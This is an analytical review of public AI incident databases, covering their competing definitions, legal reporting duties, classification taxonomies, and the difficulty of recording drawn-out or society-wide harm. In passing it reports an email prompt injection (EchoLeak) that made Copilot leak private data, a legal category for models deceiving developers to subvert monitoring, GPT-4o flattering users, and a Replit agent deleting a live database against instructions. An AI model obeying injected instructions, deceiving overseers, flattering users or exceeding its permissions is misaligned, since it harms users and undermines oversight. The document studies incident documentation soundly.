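# Studies of how AI incidents are documented and what counts as one

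## What is an AI incident, and who defines it?

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an artificial intelligence system harmed someone or something, or came close to doing so. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a lawyer filing a motion that cites cases a chatbot invented, and a fraudster cloning a voice to empty a bank account. Several groups keep public databases of such events, mostly drawn from news articles. Researchers use these databases to study how AI goes wrong, and legislators have started to write their own definitions into laws that require companies to report incidents. Because the definitions differ, an event that appears in one database may be missing from another, and may or may not trigger a legal duty to report.

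AI incident reporting is modeled on aviation. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* says commercial flight owes much of its growing safety to a shared archive of accidents and close calls, and that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. It is hard to say how much of that fall came from the archive, since equipment and training also improved over the same period. AI incident records also usually contain press coverage rather than the flight data and expert investigations found in aviation files. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examined nine American industries with mature incident reporting and found that eight relied on more than independent databases. In aviation, for instance, NASA collects voluntary reports. Pilots and crews have less to fear from reporting to NASA because it does not regulate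 airlines and can promise anonymity. For general-purpose AI, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates in only four jurisdictions as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea.

### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an alliance of organisations and individuals, runs it. Anyone can submit a report, the AIID's term for a source document such as a news article or a court filing. Editors check the report and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new record. One incident often has many reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives a count of more than 2,000 reports for some 300 incidents.

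The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is slightly older. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is independent of government and industry, according to the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. AIAAIC also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publishing, but it accepts a wider range of cases. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, covers both cases of demonstrable harm and controversies in which a system's opacity played a part.

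The OECD has its own database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which its expert group on AI incidents develops and which uses software to sort news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A small language model removes clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and if the article labels differ from the cluster's label, the most common label is used. Another model compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones on file to determine whether to merge them.

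Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found 1,505 records in the AIID and 2,249 in AIAAIC on 17 June 2026. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024, so the database had more than doubled in two years. AIAAIC's total is harder to interpret because the repository files issues as well as incidents, and the 2026 figure may well include both. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

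*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count for AIM, with 6,129 incidents from 2016 to early September 2026. This is smaller than AIM's own total because the paper excludes records without actual harm and merges duplicates. The OECD's page gives the daily intake of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The AIID and AIAAIC also differ in which incidents they include. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in their titles, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AIID, and found only six in both. The sample is tiny, but two databases that both draw on press reports would presumably overlap more if their editors were looking for the same kinds of incidents in the same sources.

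### Five definitions compared

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) count an alleged event as an incident if an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists both definitions alongside AIAAIC's and two legal terms: the "serious incident" of the EU's AI Act and the "critical safety incident" of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models.

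| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Which harms count? | Must the system malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | No, near harm is enough | Harm to people, property or the environment, read broadly | No |
| AIAAIC incident | No, potential harm is enough | Any, if the event becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | No |
| OECD incident | Yes | Health; critical infrastructure; human rights and legal protections; property, communities or the environment | No |
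| EU serious incident | Yes | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California critical safety incident | Yes, except where a model deceives its developer | Death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk | No |

The definitions differ most in the first column. Suppose someone is about to send money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, and a bank clerk stops the transfer. The AIID's editors would record this as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, and under the EU's wording it is not a serious incident. Aviation uses the word "incident" differently, which can cause confusion. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident" in aviation and becomes an "accident"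 only if it burns someone, whereas the OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm.

California's exception applies when a frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definitions differ less in the kinds of harm they cover than their wording suggests. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, read the AIID's short phrase to include psychological, reputational and political harm. Perset and Aranda cover much the same harms by placing psychological harm under health, and reputational harm and disinformation under rights. The definitions differ more in how severe the harm must be, and the two legal terms exclude most of what is in the public databases. The EU's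 text requires "serious" harm to health, property or the environment, but it counts any infringement of the relevant fundamental-rights obligations. The OECD's parallel definition of a serious incident requires a breach of such obligations to be serious as well.

Small changes in a definition's wording can change whether whole groups of cases count as incidents. Agarwal and Nene questioned whether AIAAIC entries about Adobe and OpenAI training models on other people's images and videos were incidents, but they were using an earlier, shorter OECD definition. The 2024 text lists intellectual property rights, and Perset and Aranda give copyright infringement during training as an example of harm that precedes deployment. Agarwal and Nene also judged that an AIAAIC entry on scientific journals printing papers with AI-written introductions did not meet the older OECD definition at all. AIAAIC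 has changed its own definition too. The version Agarwal and Nene quoted did not mention harm, but the 2025 version quoted by Sidhu and colleagues does. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth and colleagues (2024) observed that policy definitions already centred on harm, and mentioned "algorithmic troubles" as a broader alternative.

None of the five definitions requires a malfunction. Perset and Aranda state that "use" includes intentional misuse, and the EU's phrase is "incident or malfunctioning". The OECD started from a narrower idea. Its *Event Registry data* page, which documents how AIM worked before November 2024, uses the phrase "unexpected or unintended event", which fits a deliberate deepfake poorly.

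### Near harm, issues and hazards

A definition that includes near harm needs a criterion for what counts as near. Atherton and McGregor look at what prevented the harm. In their example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, because something outside the system prevented an injury. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

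This rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where a safety feature worked as intended, but it doesn't account for how close anyone came to being hurt. If a robot's own cut-off trips a few inches from a worker's head, there may be no incident record, although a safety engineer would surely want one. Wei and Heim's working definition of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, seems to cover both robots.

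The AIID has a tier below the incident, called the issue, for an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. For example, a paper showing that some class of models is open to a theoretical attack describes an issue. McGregor and colleagues proposed the tier in 2022, when reports that failed the incident criteria had piled up in the review queue. They took the idea from computer security, where a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists known weaknesses separately from events in which someone's data leaks through them. They also had future laws in mind. If a country fined companies for hiding incidents, a company could disclose a problem as an issue without conceding that it was an incident, and the classification could be argued later.

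The OECD's "hazard" is broader than the AIID's "issue". It includes any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as the robot that the worker stopped. AIM, the OECD's monitor, also applies the term to warnings. One entry classifies a United Nations call for urgent regulation of AI as a hazard because no specific harm had yet occurred. A count of AIM's hazards therefore includes both near-collisions and calls for regulation.

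### How the AIID's editors decide

Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated 1 October 2026, has a five-question test for admitting an incident.

1. Is there a specific event? A single occurrence or a traceable series will do. A trend or a general criticism will not.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? Editors need not know the exact model, but a source must establish that AI was involved.
3. Is the system causally implicated? If a company's AI programme exposes employee data through ordinary access controls, the AI did not cause the exposure and the case falls outside.
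4. Is there harm or credible near harm? An outage that merely annoys thousands of chatbot users fails. A court filing that someone later had to correct can pass.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essentials. Editors record allegations and do not rule on whether each one is true.

The difficult question is whether the AI system contributed to the harm. Editors do not consider a system "implicated" if the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the sole or even the main cause, and calling it implicated does not imply that its developer broke the law. Because the test is about the specific harm, a voice-cloning system can be implicated in phone fraud even though such fraud is older than voice cloning. A mother who paid because she heard what sounded like her son's voice would probably not have paid a stranger.

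McGregor and colleagues describe a case in which this reasoning is hard to apply. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. None documented a misidentification, so the editors held the reports back pending evidence of one. They also considered treating the system's mere existence as affecting Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But Palestinians might also argue that removing the cameras would leave the harms imposed by the checkpoint's human operators, and in that case the harm would not depend on the AI, as the causal test requires. McGregor and colleagues chose to file such reports as issues so that they would at least stay in the database.

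The result depends on how one describes the harm. Being stopped and controlled at a checkpoint would happen without facial recognition, but having a machine scan and match one's face would not. The 2026 wording stresses the specific harm, so it seems to favour the second, narrower description, though an editor would still need to link that harm to a specific event. The OECD's definition might cover the case more easily, since it includes a "circumstance" as well as an event and lists human rights violations as harms.

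### When a definition carries a duty

Wei and Heim wrote that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still found the definitions inconsistent, above all on whether unrealised harm counts. They see little problem with competing taxonomies, the sets of categories databases use to classify incidents, because different taxonomies help answer different questions and one database can use several. But they argue that lawmakers must eventually reconcile legal definitions that conflict between jurisdictions, because these definitions determine what a company must report, to whom and by when, and the conflicts cause friction.

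The legal definition of an incident affects whether a company must report it and how quickly. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives a frontier developer 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone can be reportable in California without being a "serious incident" under the EU's definition. A hiring system that breaks anti-discrimination law can be reportable in the EU but not in California.

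The EU's timetable has since become less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. According to two law firms' summaries, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement appears not to affect it. But Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those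 rules apply.

The original dates still apply to reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says some serious-incident reports will now go to the EU's AI Office, which now solely supervises systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

Sidhu and colleagues' case for reconciling definitions is convincing for laws that bind the same companies. New York has already moved in this direction by replacing its own thresholds (100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage) with California's definition. The case is weaker for public databases, whose editors impose no duties on anyone, and Sidhu and colleagues list whether to standardise definitions at all as an open problem. But without a shared definition, users cannot simply add the databases' counts together. Allmendinger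 and colleagues had to screen AIM's records again for actual harm before counting them alongside those of the AIID and AIAAIC.

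## What do incident records leave out, and how should they be classified?

Public incident databases usually record where an incident happened and in which industry, but seldom why the AI system went wrong. Turri and Dzombak (2023) criticised the databases for this omission in *Why We Need to Know More*. Their 2022 conference poster of the same title made the same argument and compared the fields of the AIID, AIAAIC and Where in the World is AI?, an interactive map of more than 400 harmful and helpful AI systems. For the AIID, they included the fields of a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

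| Fields in 2022 | AIID with CSET taxonomy | AIAAIC | Where in the World is AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Beginning and end | Year | Year |
| Place | Location | Country | City, state, country, coordinates |
| Sector | Sector, critical infrastructure affected, public-sector use | Sector | Domain |
| Responsible parties | Developer, party responsible, other named entities | Operator | None |
| AI system | Functions, techniques, autonomy, data inputs, type of user | Purpose | None |
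| Harm | Type, severity, deaths, cost, intent, near miss, uneven distribution, relevant laws | General and transparency "issues" | Good or bad |
| Response | None | None | None |

Turri and Dzombak concluded that the databases concentrate on sector and location and miss critical information about the causes of harm, its impact and the response to it. They are right about responses, but the AI Incident Database covered impact better than this suggests, since CSET's annotators estimated severity, deaths and cost. The annotators also had a field for causes, which the poster's table omits. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, they could choose "specification" (the system did not do what its designers or operators really intended), "robustness" (it behaved unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs) or "assurance" (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). These labels are too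 broad to help an engineer much, and CSET had applied them to only about 100 incidents.

The poster measures AI incident documentation against American aviation and computer security. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the accidents it records, NASA's confidential system holds more than a million reports, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list catalogues publicly known software flaws. Turri and Dzombak saw AI as harder to document because its failures so far have tended to depend on the particular system and where someone used it, whereas aviation problems typically come from a faulty part that many aircraft share.

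### Observable features and underlying causes

Turri and Dzombak borrow terms from biology to distinguish an incident's observable features, which they call phenotypical, from its underlying factors, which they call genotypical. They argue that taxonomies built mostly on observable features oversimplify incidents and make the underlying factors hard to find. They recommend recording more observable detail, citing NASA's reports, which are detailed enough for analysts to work back to causes. For AI, that detail might include a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

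Incident 72 in the AIID illustrates the distinction. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic in a Facebook caption. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. The record contains the observable features: the company, the task, the languages, the error and the arrest.

The cause is less clear. Press reports noted that Arabic has many dialects and that translation software often gets them wrong, so the system may have learned from too little text in the man's dialect. But the reports also said that Facebook had announced a switch to a new kind of translation model that August, so the switch may have introduced the error. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know which model translated the caption, what data it had learned from and whether the older model made the same mistake.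 The answer matters because the first problem calls for more training data and the second for better testing before an update.

### How CSET and GMF classify an incident

Of the AIID's two main taxonomies, CSET's mostly describes an incident's harm, while the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes its technical cause.

*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) announced the original version of CSET's taxonomy. In the later version, an annotator records the setting, the system and the parties involved, then decides whether the harm was tangible or intangible. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms or culture. The annotator also decides whether the harm happened, nearly happened or could still happen, and assigns it to a category such as physical health,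 financial loss or human rights.

Annotators can disagree about these decisions. In incident 72, one annotator might count the man's time in custody as an observable loss, while another might treat the arrest as an intangible violation of his rights. Paeth and colleagues report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions, examples and questions reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators draw on their own cultural and personal experience. They do not say how much remained. Sometimes the annotators also lacked the facts. In CSET's earlier version, they marked 44 of about 100 incidents "unclear/unknown" when asked whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred.

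With GMF, annotators try to infer causes that the press reports do not state. Pittaras and McGregor use incident 72 as their worked example in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*.

1. The annotator reads the reports and labels the system's goal, here "Translation".
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In another, a Chinese app translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur.
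3. Using the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge, the annotator infers the methods: "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", which means learning what words mean from the words around them.
4. The annotator then infers the likely technical causes: "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".
5. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if the confidence is lower but still above average, and explains the choice in a comment linked to a passage in the reports.

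In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 49% of labels "known" and 51% "potential". The labels for causes and methods are probably less certain than that, because the total includes goals, which Pittaras and McGregor say are nearly always known. If all the goal labels were "known", only about 39% of the other labels were.

The method is also circular, because annotators use the labels on past incidents to choose labels for new ones. An early wrong guess about translation software can spread to later translation incidents, and "Distributional Bias" might then look common partly because annotators expected to find it. Users can see this risk from the "potential" mark, but only if they keep the mark when they count labels. GMF also covers only technical causes, so it has no label for the officers' decision to arrest someone over a machine translation and is a poor fit for misuse in which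 the system worked as designed.

Neither taxonomy covers most of the database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications. A count of failure causes based on those GMF labels would have covered only about a quarter of the incidents. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that annotators still had not applied any taxonomy to the whole AIID.

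### What news reports can teach

An incident database can record a cause only if someone knows it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. They agree with Turri and Dzombak, among others, that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. They mention one exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. But regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings, which they have not done for most incidents in the database.

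*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) had the same problem with 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. Causes inside the companies and government bodies that build or use AI were missing or under-represented because these organisations disclose so little, which probably skews counts of causes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes most reported generative AI incidents to how people used the systems. That may well be true, but use is also the cause journalists can most easily see. For example, a reporter can find out that a pupil posted a fake nude of a classmate, but not that a developer mislabelled training data.

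Richards and colleagues argue that press reports are better evidence of how people react to harm. In 2023, for example, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Reports on the case described the parents' letters, the school's response, the police investigation and lawmakers' promises of new legislation. The paper's statistics on responses are harder to interpret. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged "response". Richards and colleagues suggest that the public demands more action when there is nobody to hold accountable. But editors applied the tag to company statements as well as reactions from parents and politicians, so the comparison doesn't measure public demand alone. It also includes only 48 incidents with responses.

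### Where the missing facts could come from

The AIID has already tried asking companies to report on their own incidents. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) presented a structured way to do this, modelled on computer security. Richards and colleagues later found 163 reports with the "response" tag. Only five were official responses from a developer or deployer, and none of the five had enough technical detail to learn from. One was a blog post in which Microsoft promised to learn from Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist tweets within a day of its release, but did not explain what it would do differently.

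Turri and Dzombak had suggested collecting anonymous first-hand reports from developers and users as another source, on the model of NASA's system. People notice failures that automated systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. But the most useful details could identify the sender, for example if a report quotes a training log that only a handful of engineers have seen.

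On government oversight, the 2022 poster was cautious. Turri and Dzombak wrote that voluntary, non-governmental databases encourage many people to take part, but that oversight could improve coordination, analysis and policy. Turri was more specific in May 2026, at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slides for the talk, Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, propose three measures:

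- a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials could investigate
- a channel that removes identifying details, for engineers and whistleblowers
- a database of AI systems that someone maintains before any incident occurs

The weak response to the AIID's voluntary scheme supports the case for a mandate, but a mandate only helps if companies have kept the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the evidence needed for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. It groups the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and "cognitive errors", such as misreading an instruction. To test for these causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about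 its tools. The AIID and AIM do not collect this information.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters did not stop the attack, but not whether the model treated the hidden commands as the user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help explain this, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They recommend putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete logs for a limited period, or longer if an investigation requires it or the agent does risky work. Logs contain users' private data, so keeping them longer increases the risk to their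 privacy.

Turri and Dzombak also wanted longer timelines that log changes to a system's data and each retraining. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users excessively, supports their proposal. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An incident record with only the date and the bad behaviour would omit those changes. Even access to the training history may not be enough to identify the cause, since OpenAI itself could offer only a hypothesis.

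A register of AI systems would give such a timeline a starting point. Amsterdam, Helsinki, Chile and the EU have public-sector AI registers, and Turri proposes linking entries in such registers to incident reports. If a welfare agency's fraud detector failed, investigators could then compare what officials had declared about it with what went wrong. A public-sector register would not have helped with Facebook's translation software.

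In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue of 487 records, the clearest test so far of more detailed record-keeping. They searched security advisories and researchers' disclosures as well as the press. They require each record to include how the event began, how independently the agent acted and what safeguards existed, or to mark this information as unknown. This requirement made gaps visible but did not fill them, because the researchers could not tell from their sources whether safeguards worked in 390 of the 487 cases, or how much access the agent had to its tools in any of them.

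The structured fields were still useful when Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a security test in which all 1,054 cases begin with an instruction planted by an attacker. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of these did real harm. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested for failures without an attacker. The registry cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and how they labelled them.

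### One taxonomy or several?

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene argue for a common standard. They found that the AIID and AIAAIC had incompatible fields, and that neither had fields for an incident's cause, its severity or the software version. This is true of the basic records but overlooks the AIID's optional taxonomies. They propose 30 common fields, including four for submission details that the public would not see, plus a specialised taxonomy for infrastructure such as telecoms and power grids. CSET similarly worries that if each American state or industry collects different data, nobody may be able to combine it into reliable statistics.

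Sidhu and colleagues point out that different taxonomies answer different questions. An engineer may want every incident caused by limited training data, while a civil rights lawyer may want every incident that harmed a particular minority. A single standard is unlikely to serve both well. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list solves that problem but makes old and new counts harder to compare. GMF's annotators can add labels as they go, which keeps the taxonomy current, but someone then has to recheck old incidents against each new label.

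A standard is easiest to justify for plain facts, such as the date, the system and its version, who deployed it and whether anyone was harmed. Databases could agree on those fields and still let several groups classify harms and causes in their own ways. If they standardized causes too, Agarwal and Nene's proposed field for causes would face the same problem as the Agent Incident Registry's, because a shared form does not give editors access to a company's logs.

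A shared identifier for each incident may be even more useful than shared categories. The CVE list gives every software flaw one number that researchers, companies and governments can all cite, and other catalogues classify the flaws separately. If AI incidents had similar numbers, users could tell when the AIID and AIAAIC described the same event and compare how their editors classified it.

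## How can harm that is drawn out, repeated or spread across society be recorded?

Giving each incident a shared number only works if editors agree on where one incident ends and the next begins. That is easy for a car crash but much harder for a benefits system that wrongly accuses families for years, or for a video platform that may have made a whole country's politics slightly worse.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* is the main study of such cases. Paeth and four colleagues, who edit the AIID or work on its taxonomies, reviewed the more than 750 incidents in the database and picked out ones that were hard to handle under its editing rules. They sorted the difficulties into four themes: unclear timing, repetition, harm to society as a whole, and facts that nobody can establish. They then looked at how the CSET and GMF taxonomies deal with the same problems.

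Editors know which submissions caused arguments and how those arguments were settled, and a single hard case can show that a rule has a gap. But Paeth and colleagues do not explain how they searched for hard cases or count how many incidents fall under each theme, so the difficulties could affect 5% of the database or half of it. They call the grouping tentative, and one incident can fall under several themes. They also do not test their remedies, for example by checking whether two editors who follow the same rule reach the same decision.

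### Harm without a clear start or end

The Dutch tax authority wrongly suspected thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because an algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The incident has no clear start, because Paeth and colleagues could not determine when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process. It also has no clear end, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens, and these harms continued after the accusations stopped. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* still described the scandal as ongoing in October 2021, three years after it became public and months after the cabinet resigned over it.

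The AI Incident Database records this scandal as *Incident 101*, with six reports and a single date, 1 September 2018. Because the scandal became public in 2018, the date probably marks when people noticed the harm rather than when the first family suffered it. For ongoing harm, Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to use the date it first occurred, such as that of the earliest documented discriminatory decision, and to use the date of the first public report only if they can find nothing better. This makes records easier to compare, but the basic record still has no end date, so a scandal that lasted years and a momentary crash look the same on a chart.

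Databases often date an incident long after the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents they collected from the three databases. Where they had both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases it was later by about 16 months or more. Anyone who uses the databases' dates to judge whether a new law reduced incidents could easily count many that began before the law as having happened after it.

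Drawn-out harm causes a different problem in the OECD's automated monitor, AIM. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AIM processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles published further apart can end up as separate events. A scandal that stays in the news for years might therefore be one record in the AIID and many in AIM.

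### Repeated failures and variants

The thousands of false accusations in the Dutch case could be counted as one incident or as thousands, and Paeth and colleagues leave this question open. It applies to any widely used product. A translation tool can repeat the same gender stereotype for everyone who enters a similar sentence. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely invents facts.

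Reports sometimes give enough detail to separate the events. The AIID has one record of a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and another of a Tesla whose software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But it has a single record for an American regulator's investigation of more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Reports that group crashes in this way often lack the details needed to tell them apart.

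The AIID handles repeated harm with variants, which McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2022. A variant is a separate incident with the same system and causes as a known incident and similar harm. Editors do not have time to research every repeat from scratch, so they can attach variants to the first record. In the checkpoint example, once the editors had recorded one case of facial recognition misidentifying a Palestinian, each further misidentification would be a variant. McGregor and colleagues also proposed a numbering system, in which "AIID:72.3" would be the third variant of the AIID's incident 72. The prefix identifies the database that issued the number, so national databases could cite each other's records.

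The requirement that the causes match is the rule's weak point, because press reports seldom establish causes. Two Autopilot crashes may involve the same software and similar injuries, but an editor usually cannot tell whether the software failed in the same way. Atherton and McGregor recommend that editors link two incidents as merely "related" if they do not know the system in one of them or if the mechanisms differ substantially. Editors can also open a full new record if a variant would hide differences in who was involved, where it happened or how institutions responded. These exceptions are sensible, but they make the number of variants a poor measure of how often a system fails. Repeats that nobody reports are also missing from the count under any version of the rule.

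Paeth and colleagues see specialised databases as another option. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, for instance, covers only one kind of event, so its editors can apply expertise that a general database lacks.

### Facts that nobody can recover

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to editors from facts that are unattainable for anyone. For example, a company may know which version of its model failed but not disclose it, and a law could require it to. But mandatory reporting cannot recover the facts if a customer modified the model without telling the developer, if the logs never captured the relevant input, or if someone destroyed the logs.

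Causation can be impossible to establish too, because the AIID's test depends on what would have happened without the AI system. In the Dutch case, Amnesty International also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless recovery of benefits. Even complete logs would not show how many of the same families officials would have accused without the algorithm.

Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty openly, as GMF's annotators do when they mark a cause as "known" or "potential". They acknowledge that the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty in 2024. The 2026 guide partly addresses it by having editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute, and it lets them explain doubts about the AI's role in a note. This helps someone reading a single record, but a researcher cannot sort 1,500 records by the wording of their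 notes.

### Harm to society as a whole

In the weeks around the 2020 American presidential election, YouTube may have recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. Researchers recorded what YouTube suggested as participants clicked through a series of recommended videos. According to *YouTube more likely to direct election fraud videos to users already skeptical*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the algorithm recommended an average of 12 such videos to sceptics and 4 to other participants.

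The AI Incident Database filed this as Incident 348, dated 1 November 2020. Its *YouTube users skeptical of US election results* page lists those users as the harmed party, but it's unclear whether eight extra videos harmed any of them. Paeth and colleagues see a danger to society if one regards polarising political discourse as a harm in itself. An editor who opens such a record has to make that value judgement. The Dutch scandal is easier to record because it had identifiable victims as well as national consequences.

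Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AIID indexes society-level incidents, even though these are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. They offered no method for substantiating harm to a society when no individual is clearly harmed, and left that to future reporting systems.

The 2026 guide has more specific rules. A coordinated campaign can be one incident if the same people used the same tools against the same targets for the same purpose. Editors can also keep a separate record of a single event within the campaign if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences. A long-running Russian disinformation campaign about Ukraine and one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, could thus each have a record. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to open a record for every post just to raise the count. Researchers who add up the records will still count some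 events twice unless they check the links between them.

For aggregate harm, the guide's default is stricter. Editors file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. They do the same with a statistical disparity until someone can trace it to actual decisions or transactions. Harm to society still counts if there is an event or a bounded episode, and editors can list "epistemic integrity", roughly people's ability to find out what is true, as the harmed interest.

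This narrows what counts as an incident compared with the 2024 statement. The Dutch scandal would still qualify because the authority made decisions about identifiable families. The YouTube study would probably now be an issue, although an editor could argue that recommendations around one election are a single bounded episode. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 305* is harder to defend under the new wording, since it rests on an advocacy group's allegation that YouTube's recommendations drove people towards climate denial. Atherton and McGregor, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, may see the rule on aggregate studies as a clarification, since their list of what is new in the guide includes the campaign rule but not this one.

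The guide applies by default to new records and those under active revision, so older pattern studies can stay filed as incidents while similar new ones are filed as issues. A chart of society-level incidents might then show a decline caused only by the change in filing.

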